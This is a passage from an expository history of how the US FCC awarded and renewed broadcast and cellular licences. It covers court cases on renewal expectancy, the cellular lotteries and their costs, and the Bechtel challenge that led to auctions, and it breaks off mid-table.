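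Johnson accepted part of this argument. He agreed that an outstanding broadcaster should not have to go through a long hearing because "some fly-by-night" wanted its channel. But the policy also protected stations that were merely solid, even against challengers who would do much better. He compared the policy to barring new magazines, cars or breakfast cereals unless their makers could prove that existing products did not substantially serve the public.

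The Commission had recognised that it might turn away a better applicant, but wrote that it saw no other adequate way to preserve stability. Johnson proposed two alternatives in July. The winner could reimburse the loser's fixed costs, and perhaps some of its recent spending on programmes, or the government could give the loser tax relief. Reimbursement would have made challenges more expensive, but protected investment while still letting a better applicant win. The Duke comment suggested longer licences, of perhaps eight or ten years, with a public hearing halfway through.

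The Commission's concern about investment was reasonable, but it had little evidence that the danger was large enough to justify shutting out challengers. Johnson complained that it had taken "no hard economic evidence", and eight challenges in a year were too few to show that the industry was in chaos.

### Citizens Communications Center v. FCC

Two non-profit groups, Black Efforts for Soul in Television and the Citizens Communications Center, challenged the policy in court. Two companies that had applied for channels already in use in Norfolk, Virginia, and Boston also challenged it. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the challengers on 11 June 1971.

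Wright's opinion relied on the Communications Act's requirement of a "full hearing" for an applicant whose application the Commission could not grant outright. Under Ashbacker, both rivals for a channel were entitled to such a hearing, and the court had held in the Johnston case in 1949 that it had to cover every important difference between them. The 1970 policy let the Commission decide the case on the licence holder's record alone. Wright asked how a challenger could "ever show his application is comparatively better" without a hearing on it.

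The Commission argued that it was only deciding how much weight to give a good record, which Congress had left to its judgement. Wright answered that Congress had limited that judgement by requiring the hearing. He also noted that the Commission called its policy substantive to avoid Ashbacker, which it said concerned only procedure, and procedural to avoid the rules on public notice and comment.

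The Policy Statement deterred challengers before the Commission had applied it to many cases. Nobody had filed a competing application for a television renewal in more than a year when Wright wrote that "instead of stability the Policy Statement has produced rigor mortis". An application for a station in a top market could cost as much as $250,000, and few people would spend that without a real chance of a hearing on their plans.

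Judge MacKinnon, concurring, saw the need for reasonable stability but thought only Congress could provide it in this form. When the petitioners complained that the Commission was not complying with the ruling, the D.C. Circuit (1972) declared the policy "null and void" and barred its use for any purpose.

The court still let the Commission give licence holders some advantage. Wright accepted that a challenger might carry the greater burden. He also accepted that superior past service should be "a plus of major significance", and the Commission later based its renewal expectancy on this allowance. The Duke comment therefore doubted that the ruling would restore as much competition as Wright hoped. It warned that the Commission could hold the required hearings as a formality and keep ruling for licence holders case by case without stating the policy, and that courts would find this very hard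 to detect.

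## The Daytona Beach case and the record of contested renewals

The contest for Channel 2 in Daytona Beach became the main test of how much credit the Commission could give a station for past service under the 1971 ruling. The appeals court accepted the Commission's renewal of the licence only on the second attempt. During the case, the court obtained an official count of how often licence holders had lost such contests.

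### The merits and demerits of each side

Cowles had owned WESH-TV since 1966. According to Gold's *The Recognition of Legitimate Renewal Expectancies in Broadcast Licensing* (1980), Cowles's parent company published Look magazine and owned stations in Iowa and Tennessee and 24.6 per cent of the New York Times Company.

Cowles also had two conduct problems. The first involved an FCC rule that required a station's main studio to be in the city it was licensed to serve. WESH-TV kept a studio just outside Daytona Beach, but over the years it had shifted most of its business to a second one near Orlando. The administrative law judge found that this broke the rule but gave it little weight, because he thought the shift had been gradual, with no intent to defy the rule, and saw no harm to viewers in Daytona Beach.

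The other problem was that five sister companies of Cowles, which sold magazine subscriptions by instalment, had pleaded no contest to fifty counts of mail fraud. The judge found it "inconceivable" that the parent company had not known about the abuses, unless it chose not to know. Wilkey recounts that the judge supposed such evidence would probably disqualify a new applicant. The judge nevertheless held that it did not affect the decision on Cowles, because the company's broadcasting record was a better guide to its future conduct.

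The challenger, Central Florida Enterprises, had weaknesses too. Three shareholders, who together held 10.5 per cent of its stock, proposed to work full time at the station. Two would run it only until it was well established, leaving one man with 3.5 per cent of the stock and no defined duties. The Commission gave Central some credit for having two Black part-owners, because of a recent court decision.

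The judge ruled for Cowles in December 1973. The Commission agreed in 1976, revised its explanation in 1977, and ruled for Cowles again in 1981.

| Issue | Judge, 1973 | Commission, 1976–77 | Commission, 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other media holdings (diversification) | Clear advantage to Central, but not compelling | Clear preference for Central, "of little decisional significance" | Clear advantage to Central |
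| Owners working at the station (integration) | Central's plans "very weak" | No preference for either | Slight advantage to Central |
| Studio move | Light demerit for Cowles | Slight demerit for Cowles | Violation, but of reduced weight |
| Mail fraud | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Cowles's past service | "Thoroughly acceptable" | "Superior", later "substantial" | "Substantial" |

The Commission reached its first result partly by changing what the criteria measured. On integration, it asked whether Cowles's local managers were free to run the station, and treated that freedom as equivalent to having owners on site. On diversification, it looked for proof that the parent company's other holdings had harmed viewers and found none.

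The Commission also raised the judge's rating of Cowles's service from "thoroughly acceptable" to "superior", the word the 1971 ruling had used for service that deserved major credit. In 1977 it withdrew the word, explaining that it had not meant exceptional, and described the service as "sound, favorable and substantially above a level of mediocre service". Chairman Wiley had dissented in 1976 because he did not think the service was superior, and he voted for renewal once the word was withdrawn.

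### The 1978 reversal

In September 1978 the appeals court set the renewal aside. Wilkey pointed out that Central had come out ahead on every criterion the Commission used to predict service when all the applicants were new. The Commission had then assessed Cowles's record without comparing it with anything and let it outweigh all of Central's advantages. It explained the final balance as "administrative 'feel'".

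The altered criteria also troubled him, because a challenger can easily show that a station belongs to a distant media company but can rarely prove that this has damaged the station's programmes. Requiring such proof would "effectively repeal" the diversification criterion. He was equally unimpressed by the excuses for the studio move, writing that the absence of bad faith did not make a violation less serious, though its presence could make one worse.

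The Commission asked for a rehearing and made a new argument that good past service deserved weight even if the challenger would do better in future, because secure licences encourage owners to invest. The judges called this at least a plausible reading of the public interest, but the Commission had not clearly relied on it when deciding the case and could not introduce it for the first time in court.

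A licensee's past record can therefore count as a forecast of its future service or as a reward for its past service. An average record should not defeat a challenger who seems likely to do better if the record is only a forecast, but it can if the record earns a reward. The Commission mostly wrote as if it were forecasting, but its decision made more sense as a reward.

### The second renewal

In 1981 the Commission called the case "close and difficult" but renewed the licence again, this time explaining how it had weighed the evidence. Under its new policy, minimal service would earn a station no credit, substantial service would earn a preference, and superior service would earn a stronger one. Diversification and integration would count for less at renewal than in a first award. The Commission listed Cowles's local programmes and the share of its airtime given to news and public affairs,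 and noted that seven community leaders and three public officials had praised the station.

The court affirmed on 13 July 1982, more than twelve and a half years after Cowles had applied to renew a three-year licence. Wilkey thought the new policy lawful but warned that it could turn back into automatic renewal. In a footnote, he listed fourteen terms the parties had used for Cowles's level of service, including "solid", "above mediocre" and "unexceptional", and suggested that the Commission explain the differences, if there were any.

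The facts had hardly changed since 1976, and the licence holder won again. The court could make the Commission give better reasons, but an agency that prefers the licence holder can often find reasons that survive review.

### Three reasons for renewal expectancy

In 1981 the Commission gave three reasons for defending renewal expectancy. A challenger might not deliver what it promised on paper, so viewers could lose an acceptable station and get a worse one. Owners who expected renewal would invest in good service. And since large groups owned many stations, treating every licence holder as a new applicant could lead to a "haphazard restructuring" of the industry.

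The Commission had good reason to distrust promises, because the winners of earlier contests had fallen far short of theirs. But an average record is mainly evidence that a station will stay average. *Comparing the Incomparable* argues that a qualified challenger would probably provide roughly the same service as an average licence holder, so some other difference between them should decide the contest.

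The Commission also gave some records less weight than others. In the Wabash Valley case of 1963, the challenger had a "commendable" record in AM radio, but the Commission discounted it because it came from "a different medium and city". That was reasonable as a judgment about evidence, but it meant that a challenger's record could almost never count in full, since only one company could have been running the station on that channel.

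The argument about investment depends on whether better service earns more protection. If solid service is enough to win, an owner gains nothing at renewal by doing better. In 1976, Gold notes, the Commission worried that rating Cowles below "superior" would tempt stations to lapse into mediocrity. The sliding scale of 1981 addressed this in principle by giving better service more credit, but no television station had ever lost on comparison, so the extra credit was worth very little. That record also makes it hard to believe that owners were holding back investment for fear of challengers.

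The worry about restructuring is more serious than it may look. Commissioner Hyde warned in 1965 that local investors could organise a company to fit the Commission's formula. If diversification and integration decided renewals, many chain-owned stations would be at risk, and which ones changed hands would depend on who happened to file. The Commission still preferred to regulate ownership through general rules. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its rules on owning a newspaper and a station together, which required existing owners to break up their holdings in only 16 cases.

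But this third ground has little to do with the quality of service, and it gives no reason to protect an owner with only one station. Like the Pastore bill, it would mainly preserve the results of earlier awards. Wilkey told the Commission not to "chant 'renewal expectancy'" where its reasons for the policy were weak.

### How often licence holders lost

The Commission warned in its petition for rehearing that the 1978 decision would destroy owners' legitimate expectations. The judges asked how strong those expectations had been. The Commission's lawyers supplied figures going back to January 1961, leaving out WHDH in Boston as a special case.

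| Period | What the source counts | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1965 | 2 contested renewals decided | Licence holder won both | *Comparing the Incomparable* |
| Before 1969 | All renewals, contested or not | 74 denied for any reason | *Comparing the Incomparable* |
| 1961–1978, television | 17 contests, 7 still pending | 2 holders lost, neither on comparison | Wilkey |
| 1961–1978, radio | 31 contests, 12 still pending | 8 holders lost, none on comparison | Wilkey |
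| Up to July 1982, television | All contested renewals | No holder had ever lost on comparison | Wilkey |

The count before 1965 leaves out a few contests over four-month licences, such as the one for Channel 10 in Miami.

Contests were very rare, and nearly all stations kept their licences because nobody else applied for them. The 1971 ruling mentioned about 7,500 broadcast licences, a figure that Tollin and Kirk repeat in *The Comparative Renewal Process*. With three-year terms, about 2,500 would come up for renewal each year. At that rate, 48 contests in eighteen years would be roughly one renewal in a thousand, though the estimate is imprecise because there were fewer stations in the early 1960s.

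Stations that faced a rival lost their licences more often than the usual summary suggests. Of the 29 contests that had finished by the end of 1978, the holder lost ten, though never because the Commission judged the challenger better. One television station lost for fraud, and another because its owner did not pursue the renewal. Three radio stations lost for misconduct, and the Commission dismissed five other radio stations' renewal applications and granted their challengers' instead.

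In June 1982 a radio licence holder, Simon Geller, finally lost a comparison with a challenger. The Commission found that his past programming earned him no renewal expectancy and preferred the Grandbanke Corporation for its programme plans and longer broadcasting hours. Wilkey was "somewhat reassured" by the decision. But it did not show that the Commission had stopped protecting large companies, because Geller was not one. He also had the advantage on both diversification and integration. The appeals court reversed the decision in 1984, writing that it had "too long hungered for just one instance" in which the Commission properly denied renewal expectancy.

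### RKO General

The history of KHJ-TV in Los Angeles shows how differently the Commission responded to a better rival and to a licence holder's own misconduct. The station's owner, RKO General, was a subsidiary of the General Tire and Rubber Company and held 18 other broadcast licences. Its challenger, Fidelity Television, belonged to local residents with no significant media interests. KHJ-TV relied heavily on old films and gave about 7 per cent of its airtime to local live programmes, while Fidelity proposed nearly 23 per cent for local programming.

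In 1973 the Commission rated KHJ-TV's record as average, found the two applicants essentially equal, and renewed RKO's licence. It credited RKO for leaving local managers alone, as it later did with Cowles. It also reduced Fidelity's advantage on diversification because one Fidelity shareholder had acquired a small interest in another publication, which Fidelity described as a weekly advertising paper.

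The appeals court affirmed in 1975 and described Fidelity as a poor challenger that would probably provide somewhat less than RKO. The court had some basis for this, since the hearing examiner had apparently not believed Fidelity's promise that two owners would work at the station. Even so, the case shows how much discretion the Commission had to make unequal applicants look equal.

In 1980 the Commission refused to renew the licences of KHJ-TV and two other RKO television stations. Gold cites an estimate that this could cost the company $300 million. The issue was now whether RKO was fit to hold any licence. The D.C. Circuit (1982) later explained that, in reviewing the Boston case, it had rejected two of the Commission's grounds and upheld only the finding that RKO "lacked candor". It called this a narrow ground that did not automatically apply to other proceedings. The future of thirteen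 more RKO stations was still unsettled.

### Monroe and the Chicago station

Video 44 put its Chicago television licence at risk through poor service. At the start of its 1979–1982 licence term, it ran WSNS-TV as a conventional station with a substantial amount of news and public affairs. By the end, it was broadcasting subscription television for at least 23 hours a day, including many sexually explicit films. It aired its programmes on health and Illinois affairs between six and seven on weekday mornings, and it had all but closed its local studios.

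Monroe Communications applied for the channel, and a judge ruled for it in 1985 because he thought the end of the term was the best guide to how Video 44 would behave next. The Review Board reversed him in 1988, after averaging Video 44's performance over the whole term. In the D.C. Circuit's *Monroe Communications Corp. v. F.C.C.* (1990), Judge Sentelle held this averaging arbitrary, given Video 44's "marked and apparently permanent cutback". He also held that the Commission should have considered allegations that some of the films were obscene.

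The Commission then denied renewal. Commissioner Quello concurred, stressing in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* (1990) that traditional broadcasters would keep their renewal expectancy. He dissented when the Commission confirmed the denial in July 1991. WSNS had become a Spanish-language station in 1985 and had won wide praise, and more than 57,000 people had signed petitions for its renewal. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* (1991), he accused his colleagues of ignoring six years of excellent service to make a prediction from decade-old evidence.

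The majority replied that renewal expectancy could work as an incentive only if the Commission judged stations on the licence term under review. A station that could keep its licence by improving after a challenge would have less reason to serve viewers well beforehand, and potential challengers would hesitate to file. Both sides had a point, because two of the Commission's reasons for renewal expectancy conflict here. The Commission should look at the most recent evidence to predict future service, as Quello wanted, but it has to disregard service after the term ends to reward past service fairly.

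Judge Silberman wrote in a 1990 concurring opinion, which Quello quotes, that the FCC's factors did not really predict programming and that courts had to treat them "as if [they] made sense".

### Payments to withdraw

Some contests could end without a decision because the licence holder paid the challenger to withdraw. A holder might have good reason to pay even a weak challenger. According to Tollin and Kirk, one broadcaster told the Commission that its opponents had sent it 299 written questions, and that answering just one meant reviewing 14,000 pages of records.

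Payments to challengers who withdraw distort the record of decided cases. A challenger that can expect to be paid for withdrawing may file an application it has little hope of winning, and if such weak cases reach a decision, they raise the holders' success rate. Payments can also remove strong challengers, since a holder will pay most to avoid the rival it fears most. Either way, the decided cases don't show how the Commission would have treated everyone who filed.

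In a 1990 order, the FCC questioned its earlier view that applicants who settled could collect more than their legitimate expenses. In renewal contests, it barred challengers from recovering even those expenses if they withdrew before the judge's initial decision. According to a later order, the FCC temporarily lifted this ban in September 1995, but only to let challengers recover legitimate and prudent expenses.

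The Commission also had trouble with settlements between new applicants. In 1989 it let an outsider obtain a licence by paying off those who had applied for it. Quello objected that this was a "de facto auction", and the Commission largely abandoned the practice the next year. In 2001 a party in an FCC case was still arguing that large settlements encouraged frivolous litigation.

The figures the Commission gave the court in 1978 do not show how many contests ended in payment, so the size of this distortion is unknown.

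### What a near-perfect record proves

By 1982, no television licence holder had lost its licence on comparison with a challenger. Bias towards incumbents would produce that record, but the incumbents may also have been better or their challengers weak. Some strong challengers may have settled, and others may never have filed because they expected to lose.

An example shows how expected losses affect the record. Suppose a licence is worth 100 to a challenger and a hearing costs 5, win or lose. A challenger gains on average by filing only if its chance of winning is above 5 per cent. Suppose also that there are 100 possible challengers and that, in a fair hearing, 10 would have a 50 per cent chance of winning, 30 a 10 per cent chance and 60 a 2 per cent chance. The table shows what happens if bias reduces all of these chances.

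| Type of hearing | Challengers who file | Expected challenger wins | Share of contests won by holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 40 | 8 | 80% |
| Bias cuts every chance to a fifth | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| Bias cuts every chance to a twentieth | 0 | 0 | No contests |

In the second row, bias eliminates seven of the challengers' eight expected wins, yet the holders' success rate rises only from 80 to 90 per cent, because most of the challengers who would have lost no longer file. In the third row, bias is strongest, but there are no contests from which to measure it. The success rate in decided cases is therefore a poor measure of bias, and the number of filings matters as much.

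The stakes in the example are roughly realistic for a large station. Gold cites a cost of up to $3.5 million for the initial hearing stage alone, and the estimated loss on RKO's three stations averages $100 million per station. At those figures, a challenger would need about a 3.5 per cent chance of winning to break even. For a station worth $10 million, the same hearing would require a 35 per cent chance, although a contest over a smaller station would probably cost less.

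Challengers seem to have responded to their chances of winning. Gold reports 11 competing applications in the seven years before the Commission refused to renew WHDH's licence in 1969, and 24 in the two years after. The figure of 24 is higher than the eight challenges that a congressional staff study found in the first year, perhaps because several companies could apply for the same channel. Television filings then stopped for more than a year under the 1970 policy. The quality of the stations can't have changed that quickly, so the swings in filings are good evidence that poor odds deterred challengers.

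The small number of contests also limits what we can conclude from the record. If the challenger in each of the 29 finished contests had a 5 per cent chance of winning on comparison, there would still be about a 23 per cent chance that none would win. Challengers could also hope to win without a comparison, as several did when the holder was disqualified or gave up. So a company might sensibly challenge a station in legal trouble even if it expected the Commission to prefer the holder on every other ground.

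Weak challengers explain some of the results. Fidelity's staffing plans were doubtful and Central's were thin. But the stations being challenged may have been weak too. The FCC's lawyer conceded in the 1982 argument that nobody would challenge a station they thought exceptional, and a dissenting commissioner had written that rivals filed only against "the ne'er-do-wells of the industry". Wilkey remarked that viewers would be reassured, "although a trifle baffled", to learn that even the worst television stations never needed replacing. If challengers did pick weak stations, the incumbents in these contests were worse than average, and their unbroken success is harder to attribute to merit.

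The Commission's reasoning is better evidence of bias than incumbents' success rate, because it shows how the same fact counted for different applicants. The Daytona Beach judge disregarded mail fraud that he thought would probably have disqualified a newcomer, and the Commission gave almost no weight to a challenger's advantage on diversification that could have decided a first award. After 1981 the Commission openly defended some of this unequal treatment as policy. It did favor incumbents, but neither the opinions nor the renewal counts show how many stations would have changed hands without that preference.

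## Cellular telephone licences: a reserved share, hearings and lotteries

When the FCC opened the cellular telephone business in the early 1980s, no company had a commercial licence, so no applicant could win one because of past service. Local telephone companies still gained an advantage in most cities, because the Commission had reserved half of the licences for them. It awarded the other half by comparative hearing in the 30 largest markets and by lottery elsewhere, so the cellular record shows how newcomers fared under each method.

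### Half of every market

A cellular system divides a city into small areas, called cells, and reuses the same frequencies in cells that are far enough apart. Engineers at AT&T, then the dominant US telephone company, proposed the idea in 1947. According to Gregson's *Cellular licenses*, some people in the 1970s thought AT&T should be the only operator because it had experience and had developed the technology. Motorola and smaller radio companies wanted competition. In April 1981 the Commission settled on two systems in each market. Dividing the spectrum further would have left each system too few channels to reuse efficiently, according to the FCC's *Comments on Cellular Radio* (1981), a set of answers to questions from Congress.

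The Commission reserved the Block B licence in each market for companies that already provided wired telephone service there, and Block A for companies outside the wired telephone business. Judge Wald (1997), in *MobileTel, Inc. v. F.C.C*, later explained that the Commission wanted to use the telephone companies' technical skill and local knowledge, and thought only AT&T could build systems around the country in the near future. It also wanted to avoid the hearings that Ashbacker required between rival applicants, and reserving Block B helped because few markets had more than one local telephone company. The Commission had earlier let telephone companies apply for reserved frequencies in any market, but it dropped that practice so that most Block B licences would have only one eligible applicant.

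Established firms therefore had an advantage that no hearing could have corrected, because it came from the rule on who could apply. The Commission even used their lead to push the Block A applicants to settle among themselves. It expected quick approval of the telephone company to have this effect, because the telephone company would pull further ahead the longer they argued.

*Statement of Commissioner Joseph R. Fogarty* (1981) defended the plan, arguing that the public needed cellular service at once and that telephone companies had the expertise and capital to supply it. Fogarty also cited safeguards that required telephone companies to connect a rival's cellular system to their networks on terms no worse than they gave their own, and required AT&T to run its cellular business through a separate subsidiary. These rules limited what a telephone company could do to a competitor once both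 were operating, but did not affect which of them started first. Fogarty described the reservation as lasting five years, but the Commission kept it until 1994.

Gregson reports that the telephone company launched first in most markets. The Commission decided the Block A contest for Pittsburgh on 6 March 1984, more than a year after it had licensed telephone companies, as Judge Starr noted on appeal. The lead was probably valuable. When Ameritech launched the first commercial system, in Chicago in October 1983, an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 customers placed orders within a week, compared with forecasts of 7,000 to 10,000 for the first year. A few newcomers kept pace. American Radio Telephone Service opened in Washington and Baltimore that December, though it had held an experimental licence with Motorola since 1977. In Indianapolis the newcomer launched three months before the telephone company.

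### Hearings on paper

Bill Adler, who ran the FCC's mobile services division, designed a shorter hearing for cellular contests. Applicants argued mostly in writing, without the live testimony and demands for documents that slowed broadcasting cases, and the Commission compared them on a few points. The most important was how much territory and how many people each proposed system would cover.

The FCC received nearly 200 applications for the 30 largest markets, or fewer than seven per market for both licences combined. Some applications filled five thick notebooks, and one company that applied in all 30 markets sent 240 cartons of binders. Applicants had to find transmitter sites and landlords willing to sign letters of intent. By some estimates, a hearing cost each applicant several hundred thousand dollars.

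The shorter procedure was still slow. Tollin and Kirk calculate that applicants waited an average of 752 days between filing an application and receiving a construction permit. The first 304 of those days passed before the Commission sent the case to a hearing, so cutting out witnesses could not shorten that part of the wait.

In *Celcom Communications Corporation of Georgia v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the contest for an Atlanta cellular licence. The winner, Gen-Cell, proposed a system that would reach 90,726 more people and 330 more square miles than Celcom's. The extra territory included Lake Lanier, which had more than 16 million visitors a year, and the Commission expected them to use mobile telephones heavily. The Commission also gave Gen-Cell a slight preference for its survey of demand, which had drawn its sample from the Yellow Pages. The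 administrative law judge had found no good basis for that preference, but the Commission overruled him, and the court agreed that the rivals' studies were worse.

Celcom argued that these comparisons meant little because a winner could redraw its system later. The judges answered that Celcom was too late, because it had not challenged the criterion when the FCC adopted it. But the Commission itself had said in its Pittsburgh and Chicago orders that any of the applicants could serve the public and rearrange its system to suit the market. In *Concurring Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* (1984), Quello complained that his colleagues were "denigrating the comparative process" while using it to choose winners. He thought a hearing could at least support a reasoned judgement about who was likely to give better service. If the majority was right, though, the Commission was taking two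 years to rank plans that the winner might not follow.

Coverage did not depend on a company's history, so this criterion gave no direct credit for being established. The cost of preparing a case probably favoured wealthier companies, whether or not they were already in the industry.

The Commission urged applicants to settle. Gen-Cell was a partnership between two of the original applicants for Atlanta, who merged just before the hearing. Telephone companies settled more easily because Block B rarely had a second applicant, and when it did, the dominant company could generally reach an agreement with it. Block A had as many as eight applicants in a market, and their bargaining took longer. Pressure to settle, which the Commission had expected to speed up newcomers, often left them further behind the telephone companies.

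### The lotteries

Congress authorised lotteries for non-broadcast licences in 1981, and in the spring of 1984 the Commission adopted them for every cellular market below the top 30, including markets where companies had already prepared full applications for a hearing. Quello (1984), in *Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello*, objected that these companies had relied on repeated assurances from the Commission and had now spent large sums "to speculate in ping-pong balls". He accepted lotteries for smaller markets, where nobody had filed yet.

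California Portaphone had applied for a Fresno licence before the Commission switched from hearings to lotteries, and it challenged the switch in court after losing the draw. Judge Bork upheld the switch in the D.C. Circuit's *Maxcell Telecom Plus, Inc. v. F.C.C* (1987). He thought it had done Portaphone little or no harm, since the lottery had spared the company the much greater expense of a hearing. The lottery did save Portaphone legal fees, but it gave a careful application no better chance than a careless one that met the minimum requirements.

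Gregson gives the number of applications in each round:

| Markets, ranked by size | What applicants expected when they filed | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Hearing | Nearly 200 |
| 31–60 | Hearing | More than 350 |
| 61–90 | Hearing | More than 550 |
| 91–120 | Lottery | More than 5,100 |
| Last metropolitan round, 1986 | Lottery | More than 37,000 |

Applications were already rising as the markets got smaller, but they rose about ninefold in the first round where everyone knew a lottery would decide. The FCC eventually received nearly 400,000 applications, according to *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998). That is roughly 280 for each of the 1,408 licences outside the top 30 markets.

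According to the D.C. Circuit (2003), a lottery entrant needed only a simple application and a nominal fee. In principle, the Commission also required proof that each applicant had the money and skill to build a telephone system. Businesses known as application mills met that requirement by producing near-identical engineering and financial papers for thousands of clients. The winners included a plumber, an accountant and a welder who had no intention of building anything. Some entrants agreed that whoever won would keep a majority stake and give the others small shares. In May 1985 the FCC's chairman, Mark Fowler, wrote to Senator John Danforth that many applicants "viewed this lottery as a sweepstakes" and wanted only something to resell.

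The lotteries were faster than hearings but still slow for a random draw. The FCC later put the average at 412 days for lotteries and 720 days for comparative hearings. Losers could petition to disqualify the winner, and if they succeeded, the Commission had to hold another draw.

The Commission kept the telephone companies' reserved licences even though lotteries had removed the need to avoid hearings. According to Wald, it now argued that a small rural telephone company might lose so many customers to cellular rivals that it closed, leaving some people with no telephone. It also argued that competition between two kinds of company would be healthy, and that fewer applicants would make settlement easier. Finally, it thought opening Block B to everyone would be unfair, because telephone companies had been unable to apply for it outside their own territories.

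The concern for rural service was serious, but it hardly applied to a large company in a city. The argument from unfairness was even weaker, because the restriction it was based on was part of the reservation.

An application could fail on eligibility, as MobileTel's did. In 1988 the company applied for Block B licences in two swampy areas of coastal Louisiana. Its affiliate, a telephone company with wires nearby, had recently begun serving one customer in each area by radio link. The Commission ruled that a radio link was not wired service and dismissed the application, and the court affirmed.

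### What the contests cost

Hazlett, citing work he published with Robert Michaels in 1993, estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on the cellular lotteries, an average of about $1,250 to $2,500 for each of the 400,000 applications. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending money to obtain a valuable right without producing anything for anyone else.

A lower entry price doesn't necessarily reduce the total that applicants spend. Suppose a licence would resell for $1 million and an entry costs $2,000. Entering is worthwhile on average while there are fewer than 500 entrants, and once there are 500, they have together spent the full value of the licence. Staff at the US competition agency, the FTC (1986), made a version of this argument in a letter to Fowler, and expected lotteries and hearings to cost applicants about the same overall. In the actual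 lotteries, applicants seem to have spent well below what the licences were worth, since Hazlett puts the government's lost revenue at several times the amount wasted. The rule that each citizen could enter only once per market may have helped.

The FTC letter also cites an estimate from Kwerel and Felker (1985), a paper for the FCC comparing ways to award licences. They calculated that in a hypothetical cellular market, an auction would cost about a sixth as much as a hearing or a lottery, counting government costs, private costs and delay to customers. The saving was about half a million dollars per market, which implies that a hearing or a lottery would cost roughly $600,000. At that rate, using either method in all 734 cellular markets would cost about $440 million, close to the bottom of Hazlett's range. The two estimates cover different costs, so their agreement is only rough support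 for the size of the figure.

### Renewal expectancy for telephone companies

Cellular licences ran for ten years, and about 259 were due to expire between October 1993 and 1996. In 1992 the Commission had to decide what to do if a rival applied for one of them. It considered judging the holder's record first, as under the 1970 broadcasting policy. But the D.C. Circuit had struck down that policy in the Citizens case, and the Commission thought the approach might be unlawful for cellular licences too.

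The Commission therefore promised challengers a full comparative hearing but made renewal expectancy "the most important factor". A licence holder with a good record would start with a presumption in its favour, which the challenger could try to rebut. As in broadcasting, the Commission trusted a record of service more than a challenger's proposal.

Tollin and Kirk thought even this gave challengers too much. They argued that the Citizens ruling depended on the need for many independent owners in the mass media, whereas a telephone carrier does not choose what its customers say. They also pointed out that in 1952 Congress had deleted the sentence requiring the Commission to judge renewals by the same considerations as first applications. Both men were communications lawyers who later acted for cellular companies in the MobileTel case. Their reading of the 1952 change has support in the congressional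 hearings, where Senator McFarland, the bill's sponsor, said that it would stop the Commission from comparing a licence holder with a new applicant.

Challengers for cellular licences were worse off than challengers for broadcast licences because they had no diversification rule to rely on. A small company seeking a cellular licence could not use a national telephone company's other licences as an argument against giving it another.

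The FTC staff opposed auctioning existing licences at renewal because holders would invest less, which was much the same reason the FCC had given in broadcasting. They added that anyone who could use a licence better could buy it. Under this view, newcomers would enter by paying the holder, so the first award would determine who received the money.

### Who received the licences and who kept them

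Under the reservation, newcomers could not apply for half of the original licences. Telephone companies were ineligible for the other half, Block A, so hearings gave newcomers a share of the largest markets, but usually after the local telephone company had begun selling service. Lotteries gave small applicants a far better chance of a licence than hearings would have, but were less useful to small companies that wanted to build a network. Elizabeth Maxfield, a lawyer who worked on several cellular hearings, told Gregson that some carriers left the business because they could not plan around a lottery, and that the capital went "into the pockets of random Americans".

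Resale then undid much of the original allocation. Kwerel and Felker concluded that in most cases a licence would probably end up with the same holder under an auction as under the existing methods. The FTC staff agreed that resale largely determined who held licences in the end, and expected the buyers to be the firms that could serve customers most efficiently. Kwerel and Strack (2001) were more cautious in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, noting that small businesses had bought licences successfully but that resale could take years, especially when a company needed licences from many separate owners and one held out for more money.

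These authors all argued for auctions, and they relied more on economic reasoning than on a count of who held each licence. Two cases suggest that some licences moved towards large telephone companies, though they don't show how common this was. James Dwyer, who had pressed the FCC in the 1970s to open the cellular market to competition, later led several wireless companies, and AT&T bought the most recent of them. The FCC's *In re Applications of Southwestern Bell Mobile Systems, Inc* (1996) concerns a telephone company's subsidiary that wanted unserved territory on Chicago's Block A, the half originally reserved for newcomers.

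A lottery winner who sold the licence profited from winning, and the buyer may well have run a better network. But giving licences to newcomers did not keep them in the business, because the lottery did not require winners to build or operate the systems themselves.

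## The end of comparative hearings and the turn to auctions

While the FCC was awarding cellular licences by lottery, it kept comparative hearings for full-power radio and television stations. Those hearings ended because of a dispute over a small FM station in Selbyville, Delaware. One applicant, Susan Bechtel, challenged the FCC's preference for owners who would work full time at their stations (the integration criterion), and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in 1993. Within four years Congress had barred the FCC from comparing incumbents with challengers at renewal and ordered auctions for most new commercial stations.

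### The Selbyville applicants

Four applicants wanted the station, which would serve about 35,000 people. In *Bechtel v. F.C.C.* (1992), Judge Silberman described the three still in the case.

Anchor Broadcasting was a partnership of four old friends with equal shares, none of whom had lived in the area or run a radio station. One of them, Herman Stamps, was a retired dentist with three homes and a yacht. He promised to move to Selbyville and manage the station full time, and the other three pledged in writing to stay out of management. Galaxy Communications belonged to Alexander Soroka, a retired Westinghouse employee who also promised to work at the station full time. He denied that his son, a radio engineer, would have much influence on how he ran it. Bechtel had spent holidays in the area for about 40 years. She planned to hire and supervise an experienced general manager, so she claimed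 no integration credit.

Bechtel's signal would have reached 40,465 people, about 21 per cent more than Anchor's 33,350. The administrative law judge gave her only a "very slight" preference for this, because the area already had at least five stations. He gave Anchor and Galaxy full integration credit and broke the tie in Anchor's favour, largely because its owners were Black. The Review Board doubted that Stamps would move and chose Galaxy, but in 1991 the commissioners reversed the Board and chose Anchor.

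Bechtel argued that the FCC had changed its other rules so much since 1965 that the integration criterion no longer made sense. For instance, the Commission had stopped counting passive investors when it measured integration, and it had cut the time a winner had to keep a station before selling it. The commissioners replied that her argument belonged in a separate rulemaking, but the court disagreed. Because the FCC had adopted the criterion in a policy statement, without the public comment that a binding rule requires, it had to be ready to defend the criterion whenever an applicant challenged it. The court sent the case back for the FCC to answer Bechtel's argument.

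### How the Commission scored integration

By this time the Commission measured integration with a formula. Judge Williams (1993), in *Susan M. Bechtel, Petitioner, v. Federal Communications Commission, Respondent*, set it out when the case returned to the court. Each owner who planned to work at the station received a score, and the Commission added the scores together:

score = 10,000 × ownership share × (weekly hours ÷ 40)²

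A lead of 1,250 points was a "clear" advantage, which local residence, civic work and broadcasting experience could not overcome. An applicant with that lead normally won the station if it met the basic requirements and owned no other media.

| Proposed manager | Share counted | Hours a week | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
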